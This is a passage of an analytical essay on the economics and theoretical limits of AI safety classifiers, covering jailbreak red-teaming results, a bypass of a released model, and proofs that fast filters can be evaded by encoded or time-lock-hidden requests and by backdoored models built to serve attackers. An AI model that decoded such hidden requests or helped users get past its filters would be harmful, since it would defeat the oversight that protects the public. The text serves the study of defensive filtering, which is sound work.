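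Stranisci and colleagues found a possible case of this. All three guards flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people more often than sentences that mentioned cisgender people: 38% versus 22% for Llama Guard, 48% versus 33% for MD-Judge, and 68% versus 44% for Qwen3Guard. Some of the gap could reflect real differences in the web pages, but if many of these flags are wrong, the guards' agreement about them is not evidence of accuracy.

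Classifiers can disagree even when they are trained on the same data with the same definitions. Some of a model's internal values are set at random before training starts. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, retrained toxicity classifiers with different random starting values. The versions were about equally accurate on average, but for about 30% of the texts, at least one version gave a different verdict from the others. Any two versions would disagree on fewer texts than this.

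### Cases that people disagree about

The retrained classifiers disagreed on some texts that people had labeled unanimously, so classifiers can disagree about cases that people find easy. But people also disagree with each other, and sometimes with themselves. Stranisci and colleagues' annotators marked some sexual advertisements for removal because they objectified sex workers, but marked similar ones to keep because removing them would make sex workers less visible. Both concerns are reasonable, and an operator has to decide which matters more.

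Many comparisons leave such cases out. For their overall results, Hartmann and colleagues used only texts with unanimous labels from two of their four datasets. Hu excluded statements in the middle of one dataset's toxicity scale. Choi and colleagues kept only examples that at least two of three language models put in the same category. Excluding these cases makes the labels more reliable, but it probably makes filters seem to agree more than they would on ordinary traffic.

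Labelers seem to agree more when they follow a written policy. Suleymanov and colleagues had three people label responses to jailbreaks under a published safety policy, and their kappa was 0.79. Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 label 150 texts under a shared policy, and the two models agreed on 144 of them, with a kappa of 0.92.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.46 for Stranisci and colleagues' students, who judged different and deliberately difficult material. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are also much more capable than the small guards in the other studies, so the policy may not fully explain the agreement. Still, 0.92 shows that separately developed models can agree almost fully when they apply the same rules to fairly clear cases.

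### How much of the blocklist pattern carries over

Metcalf and Spring's three explanations for low overlap between lists have rough equivalents for classifiers. The behaviour a list-keeper tracks corresponds to a classifier's definition of harm, the detection method to the classifier's design and threshold, and the vantage point to its training data. But training data limits a classifier much less than a vantage point limits a list-keeper, because a classifier can often recognise unfamiliar requests. It also receives every request it has to judge, so nobody needs to find the request first.

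This probably explains most of the difference in overlap. The guard models' kappas of 0.30 to 0.66 are well above the 0.08 and 0.16 for the domain lists, even though the guards' developers used different policies. The 96% figure for domains does not imply that AI filters are equally fragmented.

Filters that agree closely can still be incomplete, because they can miss the same violations. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports that filters caught an average of only 48% of the violations in its social media tests. They did much worse on people misrepresenting their identity than on hate speech, which suggests that developers as a group had paid less attention to misrepresentation. When filters miss different violations, combining them can catch more.

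More training data can correct a filter's errors on financial jargon, and it may reduce the effects of chance and misleading shortcuts. It can't determine whether a general explanation of lock-picking is acceptable, or whether a filter should block pirated software at all, because someone has to decide that before labeling the new examples. If two companies choose different policies, better training will make each filter match its own company's policy more closely, but the filters will still disagree where the policies differ.

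## What it costs to attack a filter and to maintain one

Some people will try to get past a company's filter, whatever policy it enforces. An incomplete filter can still stop most of them if beating it takes more time or money than the result is worth. But running a filter is also a burden, and much of that burden falls on people who ask harmless questions.

### Two costs to compare

An attacker first has to find a technique that gets past the filter, which costs an amount D. Each use then costs a smaller amount c and brings in something worth v. If the technique works n times before the defender blocks it, the attack pays off when:

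n × (v − c) > D

Suppose each success is worth $100, each use costs $1 and the technique works 1,000 times. The attacker can spend up to $99,000 on finding it without losing money. If the defender blocks the technique after 50 uses, that limit falls to $4,950. Blocking the technique 20 times sooner therefore deters this attacker as much as making it 20 times more expensive to find.

The defender has to find the technique, block it and accept the false positives that the block causes. Finding and blocking the technique each happen once, while the false positives continue for as long as the block stays in place. Suppose a new rule wrongly blocks one harmless request in 100,000, on a service that receives 10 million requests a day. It will block about 100 harmless requests a day, or 36,500 a year, even if the attackers give up after a week.

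A filter is hard to keep effective when an attacker needs far fewer resources to get one more item past it than the defender needs to deal with that item. Filters for malicious domain names can come close to this situation.

### Domain names that cost almost nothing to generate

Some malware generates its own domain names and can compute a new series every day. The criminals behind it can run the same algorithm, so they register one or a few of the names and wait for infected machines to look them up. If a defender blocks those names, the criminals can choose from thousands more the next day.

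The Conficker worm generated 50,000 domain names a day. In a 2009 thread on NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, one participant wished name servers would refuse to look them up. Another called this an extremely bad idea because some already belonged to legitimate owners, including France's national railways. A third had tried something similar while testing a product and found that people had to check such lists by hand. If one name in 10,000 belonged to an innocent owner, blocking them all would cut off five legitimate sites a day.

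Long lists also slow the equipment that checks traffic against them. *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine et al., 2023), a document from the body that publishes internet standards, notes that defenders sometimes settle for reasonable coverage of the possible names instead of a theoretically complete list.

Once a defender has worked out the algorithm and can list the names in advance, the criminals need a new algorithm and a way to get it onto machines they have already infected, which is much more work than registering another name. The new algorithm also sets the defender back. Metcalf and Spring found that good detection of one malware family's names did not seem to carry over to another's, and they advised defenders to use other protections alongside blocklists.

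### Blocking methods instead of items

*The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), a blog post by David Bianco, ranks the things a defender can block by how much trouble each block causes the attacker. Bianco wrote it after a security company published a detailed report on a hacking group. Defenders focused on the report's long list of domain names and paid little attention to its information about how the group's tools behaved.

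| What the defender blocks | What the attacker has to do next |
|---|---|
| The hash of a malicious file | Change any bit of the file |
| An IP address | Switch to another address, with very little effort |
| A domain name | Register, pay for and host another one |
| Traces that a tool leaves on a network or computer | Work out what gave the tool away, then fix it |
| The tool itself | Find or build another tool and learn to use it |
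| The method | Learn a new way of operating |

An attacker may not notice a block at the bottom, but a block at the top stops the attacker's methods from working, so they have to start again or give up.

The parts of a harmful prompt can be ranked in a similar way. An attacker can reword a request in seconds, but may need days to replace a jailbreak technique that a classifier has learned to recognise.

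Broader blocks also catch more innocent activity. Paine and colleagues add this drawback to the pyramid, noting that false positives usually increase towards the top. A file hash identifies one file, so it produces almost no false alarms, but a harmless program can easily share a network trace with a hacking tool. They recommend combining broad indicators. If two independent indicators each match 1% of harmless traffic, only 0.01% of it will match both.

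They also recommend keeping entries that are easy to evade, because attackers don't always change what they could change. Their example is APT33, a hacking group that the security industry considers state-sponsored. It used fairly unsophisticated techniques for such a group, and they report that shared lists of indicators still worked against it. Attackers have to notice a block and make the effort to respond, so a list that is easy to evade in theory can still stop some capable people.

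### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose an AI provider receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. The filter therefore raises 95 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones (9,999,900 × 0.0005), so only 1.9% of its alarms are correct.

The filter is reasonably good. It flags 95% of harmful requests and 0.05% of harmless ones, so a harmful request is 1,900 times as likely to set it off. Multiplying the odds that a request is harmful by this figure, called the likelihood ratio, gives the odds after an alarm. Here the alarm raises the odds from about 1 to 100,000 to about 1 to 53.

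| Harmful requests per 10 million | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 100 | 0.005% | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 950 | 5,000 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 9,500 | 4,995 | 66% |

When just 100 requests are harmful, half the alarms would be correct only if the filter wrongly flagged at most about one in 105,000 harmless requests. Staff would need about 425 hours to review all 5,095 alarms in the first row at five minutes each.

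The detectors that Metcalf and Spring tested on generated domain names had much lower likelihood ratios. The average ratio across the detectors was 427 for names from the Kraken malware family, 30 for Cryptolocker, and 0.78 for Suppobox, whose names consist of ordinary words. A ratio below 1 means that an alarm is evidence that a name is not malicious, so the criminals behind Suppobox made these detectors worse than useless just by changing their style of name.

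As a filter's coverage rises, each additional catch tends to bring more false alarms. Suppose the AI provider receives 100 harmful requests and 10 million harmless ones, and can raise coverage from 95% to 99% by accepting a false positive rate of 0.1% instead of 0.05%. The filter would catch four more harmful requests and raise 5,000 more false alarms, or 1,250 for each extra catch, compared with about 53 for each of the first 95. The change is worthwhile if one missed request does more damage than 1,250 wrongly blocked ones, which may well be true when the request is for help with a biological weapon but seems unlikely when it is for a rude joke.

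### What Anthropic's classifiers cost, and how well they held up

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on the effort needed to attack its filters and to maintain them. It calls the filters Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on synthetic examples that a model writes from a "constitution", a set of rules about what to allow and block. For example, a rule might allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

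In Anthropic's test of a prototype filter, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make the guarded model answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a single jailbreak that worked on all ten, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computation.

The version that Anthropic announced in February 2025 had smaller drawbacks. On 10,000 artificial attack prompts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It raised computing costs by 23.7% and the share of real conversations that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals amounted to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 and was not statistically significant.

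Anthropic then invited the public to attack this system for a week. The 339 participants who got past at least one of the eight questions spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. The system held for five days, but by the end four participants had obtained answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total. The test was easier than a real attack. Participants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal operation it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them.

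The system Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026 has the two-stage design explained earlier, with a probe that takes little compute followed by a larger classifier. Combining their scores works well because their mistakes are less similar than those of two ordinary classifiers. The researchers developed this design in steps and had people attack each version. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

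| Design | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Per 1,000 attempts | Relative cost of computation | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and response, as in 2025 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 28% | 0.036% |
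| A probe, then a classifier (final system) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and no attack obtained answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

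The saving in computation is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If the final system were as easy to beat as the first design in the table, testers would have found on average about 3.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer designs together were beaten 8 times in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the first. That is better evidence that reading prompt and response together helps, although the prizes and questions also changed between tests.

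The improvement in refusals is also smaller than it looks. Anthropic compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, a drop of 87%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third.

The cost of an attack is hard to estimate from these tests. The testers spent 1,736 hours in total and found one high-risk attack, but the person who found it needed only 30 hours. An attacker who knew they had that person's skill could plan on a week's work, while one who hired testers at random should expect to pay for far more. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the prize programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design in the table, with substantial effort and automated tools.

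Attacks that get past a filter can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a multiple-choice science exam while using two of the attacks that had worked on the older classifiers. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other, where guessing would score 25%. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore receive answers too unreliable to use. However, the difference between the two results suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces accuracy less.

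### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had extra safeguards so that anyone could use it, while Mythos 5 went only to a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic expected motivated attackers because the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which criminals could profit from. The company thought it was probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aimed to make the remaining ones require enough time and resources that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale.

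One way to do that is to block more of the requests that are probably harmless, which widens the safety margin. Suppose clearly harmful requests score at least 0.8 and the classifier blocks everything above 0.5. An attacker has to disguise a harmful request enough to lower its score by at least 0.3. If the operator blocks everything above 0.3 instead, the disguise has to lower the score by at least 0.5, which is presumably harder. A weaker disguise at best moves the request into the band between the threshold and 0.8, where the classifier still blocks it. But most requests in that band are harmless, and the classifier blocks those too.

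For computer security, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups.

| Kind of request | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of them |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Block them until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other available models can also find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
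| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, fixing known flaws | Allow them, with occasional false alarms |

Anthropic made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch. In biology and chemistry it went further and had its classifiers send most requests to a less capable model, at that time Opus 4.8. Early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. A false positive rate of 5% would be 100 times the 0.05% rate and would mean about 500,000 false alarms in the earlier example with 10 million requests.

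Fortune (2026) reported criticism from AI researchers and developers the day after the launch. One critic argued that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific and technological progress. Others praised the model, including Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who found it better than basically every other public model "by a considerable margin".

Evaluators had trouble working out which model they were testing. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Claude Code recorded each fallback to another model in a separate log, not in the answer. Developers using Anthropic's API got a refusal unless they had turned the fallback on. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. The figure was about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks.

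The filter's false positives had little effect on average scores. When the testing company Vals AI counted refusals as failures instead of letting Opus 4.8 answer, Fable 5's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 93% to 56%, so the classifiers must have blocked at least 37% of the questions. These are exam questions with published answers, so practically all those blocks were false positives. A biology student would have run into the filter constantly, though programmers who never asked about science might hardly have noticed it.

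### The June bypass and the August rewrite

Researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards within days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government applied export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

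Anthropic considered the bypass minor because, in its tests, several less capable models could find the same flaws and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It applied the same reasoning in the draft scale for rating jailbreaks that it published after the suspension. The scale scores a technique on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. A technique that scores zero on the first criterion gets the lowest rating regardless of its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before then would have been severe, but the same output today would rate zero because every scanner detects it.

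In the earlier formula, v is the gain over the attacker's next-best option, so a bypass that provides nothing new isn't worth even a small D. This is a sensible way to measure harm, but Anthropic wrote the scale and had an obvious interest in a low rating. The government's first reaction suggests it saw the matter differently.

The company then trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies only to this one known technique, not to attacks in general. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase. By Anthropic's account, government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models became available again the next day.

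The burden went far beyond the retraining. Users lost access for nearly three weeks because of a technique that, on Anthropic's account, gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models. Before the launch, Anthropic had already moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards. Afterwards it set up a programme for outsiders to report jailbreaks and began creating a team to watch the reports around the clock. It also keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days to help it detect new attacks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluations under that rule because Anthropic would have stored the test's secret questions.

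In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked a range of experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks, in which a weaker model handles the request, fell by about 85%, so only about 15 of every 100 questions about symptoms, lab results or coursework that had triggered the filter would still do so. Professional biologists gained little because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5.

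Anthropic defended the original classifier's breadth on two grounds. First, dangerous and beneficial biology can look the same. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. Second, waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

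The second reason holds up fairly well, because two months of work did remove most of the fallbacks. The change's effect on coverage is less clear. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but published no before-and-after figures for the harmful requests it misses. The company says the classifier became better at fine distinctions and that its boundary became less cautious. Both changes reduce false alarms, but a less cautious boundary can also let more harmful requests through.

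Both filters were still in place when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model in two versions, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Organisations doing legitimate work in those fields can apply for Mythos instead.

### Endless patches or a rising price

These events could be the start of an endless cycle. Someone finds a bypass, the company retrains the classifier, the retrained classifier blocks more harmless requests until the next rewrite, and then someone finds another bypass. Nothing in the Fable 5 case suggests that the cycle will end, and Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks.

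Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe what Microsoft's security testers learned from attacking the company's own AI products. Their last lesson is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete, but they don't consider it futile. The practical goal, as elsewhere in computer security, is to make a successful attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it. They recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models, and point out that laws can also raise the cost by punishing attackers.

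Bullwinkel and colleagues hope that today's attacks on AI models will become less of a problem, as buffer overflows did. These software flaws were a major problem in the early 2000s and still exist, but layers of defence and safer software design have made them much less serious. The comparison gives denylists only limited support, since much of the improvement came from design changes that removed the underlying weakness. Early in 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues still thought that jailbreaking most models took few resources, and they found that simple techniques often worked as well as sophisticated ones.

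Attacks seem to have become harder since then, at least on the systems Anthropic tested most heavily. Before launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 in a prize programme without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first attempt.

Patching also looks less futile under the cost model, because before paying to develop a technique, an attacker considers how long it will last. Each quick repair lowers n, which reduces how much the next attacker can afford to spend. The turnover formula also favors quick patching, since faster detection raises coverage. A defender can therefore stay ahead even if the patching never ends, provided that repairs remain quick and don't add too many false positives. The August rewrite suggests that false positives don't have to increase with every change.

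But the effort that deters one attacker may not deter another. If the person who finds a universal jailbreak posts it online, a thousand others can use it without repeating the search, so D matters only to the first attacker. Hours of human work may also become a poor measure of effort as software does more of the searching. The experts who beat Cunningham and colleagues' third design already used automated tools, and Anthropic uses an automated attacker in its own tests.

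A filter's value also depends on what other models offer. An attacker who can get the same help from an unguarded model has no reason to pay for a bypass, even a cheap one. A filter on a leading model therefore protects mainly the capabilities that unguarded models lack, and only until they catch up. This makes the defender's job easier in one respect, because a bypass has to stay expensive only for months or years.

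Attackers who need to succeed only once are the hardest to deter. Someone selling access to a jailbreak needs it to keep working, so a quick repair ruins the business. A group that wants instructions for a biological weapon may need only one good set of answers, and a repair the next day comes too late. For such a group, n can be 1 and v can be enormous, so the defender has to make D very high from the start. This is a reason to begin with a filter that blocks nearly all biology content and narrow it later, even though almost everyone it blocks is harmless.

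## Whether a complete filter is impossible in principle

Even if the contest over Fable 5's filters never ends, that wouldn't prove that a complete filter is impossible, since better filters may still come. Several researchers have looked for a proof that no filter can be complete. Their arguments rest on very different assumptions, and most rule out less than they seem to.

### A program that does the opposite of what its detector predicts

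The oldest of these arguments concerns computer viruses, programs that copy themselves into other programs. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, asked whether a detector could correctly determine whether any given program is a virus.

Suppose someone builds such a detector, D. An attacker can then write a program, which Cohen called the "contradictory virus", that works like this:

1. Run D on this program's own code.
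2. If D answers "virus", do nothing.
3. If D answers "not a virus", infect another program.

For any virus detector D, an attacker can write a program that runs D on itself and infects something only if D labels it "not a virus". If D labels the program "virus", the program is harmless and the label is a false alarm; otherwise, D has missed a virus. No detector can therefore always be right. Logicians call this a diagonal argument.

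Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, reaches the same result in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can decide this correctly for every program. Evans takes any program P and builds a new one that runs P and then infects a file. The new program infects the file only if P finishes, so a perfect virus detector would also solve the halting problem. P might infect something itself before it finishes, so Evans first redirects its changes to a temporary copy of the files.

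Cohen's argument rules out a virus detector with neither false positives nor false negatives, but it doesn't rule out one that catches every virus. A detector that flags every program as a virus never misses a real one, although it is wrong about the contradictory virus.

Cohen also concluded from it that defenders can detect any particular virus, but attackers can get around any particular detector. In Cohen's example, a virus marks infected files with 1234567 on the first line, so the defender refuses to run files that start that way, and the attacker changes the mark to 123456. Cohen thought defenders might accept some false alarms and misses to catch a large number of viruses, which is how most filters work today.

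A similar argument shows that no program can always determine whether two versions of a virus are equivalent. *Metamorphism* (2026) restates a related result, that no program can always recognise one virus as an evolved form of another. Therefore, no general method can recognise every rewritten version of the viruses on a blocklist.

### Why the argument needs programs

The contradictory virus defeats its detector because its behaviour depends on the detector's answer. But a filter's answer doesn't change whether a request in ordinary prose is harmful. Suppose someone writes, "If your filter lets this through, tell me how to poison my neighbour." The request is still harmful when the filter blocks it, so the filter is right to block it.

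The halting problem doesn't apply to prose prompts either. A program can run forever, so watching it for any length of time may not settle what it will eventually do, but a chatbot with a limit on response length always finishes. An operator could therefore find out how the model would respond to a prompt by running it, though someone would still have to judge whether the response was harmful.

The argument does apply to filters that must predict what code will do, which matters more as AI models write and run more programs. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends it well beyond viruses. It shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for all programs, any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. A filter can easily check whether code contains the word *password*, because that depends only on the text, but no filter can correctly determine for every program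 whether it will ever print a customer's password, because that depends on the program's behaviour.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, applied Rice's theorem to language models that read or write code. They concede that the theorem "does not technically apply" to real computers, which have limited memory. A program on such a computer must eventually either finish or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. But a program with 300 bits of memory can have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, so waiting for a repeat is often hopeless.

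A time limit makes the question easier, but always answering correctly can still take a lot of computation. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that must decide whether a program will do something forbidden within T steps. The gatekeeper can find out by running the program in isolation for T steps. Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that does much less work must sometimes be wrong or decline to answer. The proof is a diagonal argument similar in form to Cohen's. A program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts, so any answer that arrives early enough for the program to act on it within T steps is wrong.

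Pérez-Acle finds that if the rule is never to perform a certain action, a gatekeeper with no time limit can confirm every violation by running the program until it happens. But no method can confirm every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones. For example, a program might check even numbers in turn and perform the forbidden action if it finds one above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes. It is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and nobody had proved or disproved the conjecture when Pérez-Acle wrote. A denylist could in theory grow to include every unsafe program, but each one would be added only after it had broken the rule, and a filter has to decide before that happens.

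### Coded outputs and harmless parts

Glukhov and colleagues wanted a result that also holds for texts of limited length, so they considered encryption instead of programs. If a model encrypts a harmful answer and the user can decrypt it, the encrypted text is as harmful as the original. They therefore require an output filter to block any text that the user could turn back into a harmful one.

Suppose a model can give only four answers, A, B, C and D, of which C and D are harmful. A user tells the model to write A in place of C. The filter sees only the output, so it can't distinguish an A that means A from an A that means C. Another user might have a code in which B means D. To be certain of stopping every harmful answer, the filter has to block all four. Likewise, in the general theorem, a filter must permit everything or nothing if users may have any code and the filter can't detect which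 one they are using.

The proof is valid, but it assumes that a filter must rule out harm with certainty. If one user in a million has a code in which A means C, blocking A stops that user and inconveniences the other 999,999. An operator could reasonably let A through. The operator needs to know the probability that a particular output is in code, which the theorem doesn't give.

The theorem also assumes that the model can follow the user's code accurately, which Glukhov and colleagues thought might not hold for the models of 2023. That objection is weaker now that models routinely run code. More importantly, the filter in the theorem doesn't see the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues say their strict result doesn't cover filters that read both sides of an exchange, as Anthropic's newer classifiers do. Such a filter can see the user's instructions for the code, but predicting what complicated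 instructions will do is difficult for the same reasons as predicting what programs will do.

Glukhov and colleagues also describe harmful results that a user assembles from harmless parts. For example, several pieces of software may each have ordinary uses but do damage when combined, and a user could request each piece in a separate conversation. Each request would look harmless to a filter that checks one conversation at a time. In the extreme case, a model allowed to answer only yes or no could still reveal a long text over many questions.

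A filter could therefore block every harmful response and still fail to prevent harm, because a user can combine responses that are each harmless. Checking a user's whole history would help, but people can use several accounts or get the parts from different companies. However, the user must know which parts to request and how to combine them. For example, a model that supplies the letters of the alphabet doesn't reveal a secret text, because the user must already know the text to put the letters in order. For this reason, Glukhov and colleagues say that the practical risk needs to be assessed case by case.

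### Filters that run much faster than the model

A more recent theorem, from Ball, Gluch and colleagues' *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), is closer to a chatbot provider's situation. It concerns a filter that checks prompts before they reach a powerful model. The filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internal workings. It must also accept nearly all prompts from some varied source of innocent ones, so it can't succeed by blocking everything.

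The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are locked messages that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computation. Making a puzzle is quick, but solving it takes a large number of steps, t, that must be done one after another, so using more computers doesn't speed it up.

The original design, from 1996, uses repeated squaring. The solver starts with a number r, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by n, and repeats this t times. The result is:

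r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two large primes known only to the puzzle's maker. A small example shows the maker's shortcut. Let n = 5 × 11 = 55, r = 2 and t = 10. The solver starts with 2 and squares repeatedly modulo 55, getting 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and finally 16. The maker knows the primes, so they can replace the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 with its remainder after division by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40, which is 24. The result, 2²⁴ mod 55, is also 16. With realistic primes and a t of one billion, the solver needs a billion squarings and the maker only a few thousand multiplications.

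The attacker in the proof encrypts a harmful request with a key that can be found only by solving the puzzle. Together, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random bits, which the attacker uses to choose among wordings that an innocent user might have written. For example, if innocent users ask for poems about rain and poems about snow equally often, the choice between them can carry one bit. No fast filter can distinguish the finished prompt from an ordinary request.

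Ball and colleagues then construct a model that recovers the bits from the wording of such a prompt, solves the puzzle and carries out the hidden request. If it finds no hidden request, it responds as the original model would. Their main theorem states that if time-lock puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter significantly faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

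Nobody has proved that these puzzles exist, though cryptographers have studied them for decades. A quantum computer could break the 1996 design, but newer designs are based on a problem that may resist quantum computers.

A bigger limitation is that the theorem shows only that some such model exists. Ball and colleagues call its behaviour "contrived and deliberately pathological". A provider that trained its own chatbot has little reason to suspect that the chatbot contains a routine for solving puzzles hidden in people's choice of words. The theorem is more worrying for a company that buys a model from a supplier it doesn't trust, because someone could add such a routine to any model and ordinary tests wouldn't reveal it.

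The authors reply that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016, a thief took over $60 million by exploiting a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that had seemed like a theoretical edge case. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes some direct evidence about chatbots. In an October 2025 experiment, harmful requests got past the filters of several commercial models when written in a simple code, with no real cryptography, that the models could decode but the filters couldn't.

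That experiment confirms that a gap in ability between filter and model can matter in practice. But its prompts contained decoding instructions, which a better filter could learn to recognise, whereas the theorem's prompts contain nothing suspicious. Quanta Magazine goes too far in concluding that the theoretical results should hold for any filter-based system. The theorem shows that no method can produce a reliable fast filter for every possible model, but such a filter may still exist for a particular model.

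Lecture notes from MIT (2026) define how much faster the filter must be by giving the model t steps and the filter t^ε, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε is 0.5 and the model can take a trillion steps, the filter gets a million. A filter that always uses 1% of the model's computation exceeds this limit once t is large enough. But it probably still couldn't solve the 1996 puzzle, because nobody knows how to do the squarings in a hundredth of the steps without the primes.

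### Harmful outputs that look safe

Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about filters that check the model's response together with the prompt. They show that for every model, there is a second model whose outputs are harmful by some standard, but no efficient filter can tell those outputs from the first model's. The proof also relies on time-lock puzzles, but this theorem holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

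The new model hides a puzzle in its choice of words, and the standard for what counts as harmful depends on the puzzle's solution. Solving the puzzle would take too long for any realistic filter, but the model can create it quickly because it has the primes used to construct it.

This theorem depends on a peculiar definition of harm. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the proof constructs the new model and the new definition together. Ball and colleagues imagine that the harm is discovered when someone acts on the output, rather than computed in advance.

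The paper acknowledges that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. If any competent chemist can see that a response contains instructions for making a nerve agent, the theorem gives no reason to think a filter must miss it. The theorem is more relevant to advice with hidden consequences, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. A filter might need to predict what would happen if the company followed the plan, which could be very hard even for a filter more capable than the model.

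### Filters as capable as the model, or inside it

The main theorem about prompts no longer applies if the filter can do as much computation as the model. The filter could then solve the puzzle itself, or run a copy of the model in isolation and inspect the response before releasing anything. This would roughly double the computation needed for each request. Ball and colleagues object that a company with a trustworthy filter that powerful might as well use it in place of the model, and that the filter would itself need to be made safe. The objection is weaker when the company generally trusts its model and only wants a second check.

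A filter as powerful as the model is still not enough if the model is designed to help attackers. In two further theorems, the model either shares a secret key with malicious users or publishes a key they can use to encrypt their requests. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no filter that runs in a realistic amount of time can then tell the harmful prompts from innocent ones. Both theorems again assume that someone has built or altered the model for this purpose, so they don't apply to ordinary use of other models.

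Paraphrasing every prompt to destroy hidden messages doesn't solve the problem either. Ball and colleagues show that attackers could still get a message through if they had a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in text, that survived the paraphrasing. How far this result applies depends on which edits a watermark can survive, and Ball and colleagues note that fully provable watermarking is still beyond the state of the art.

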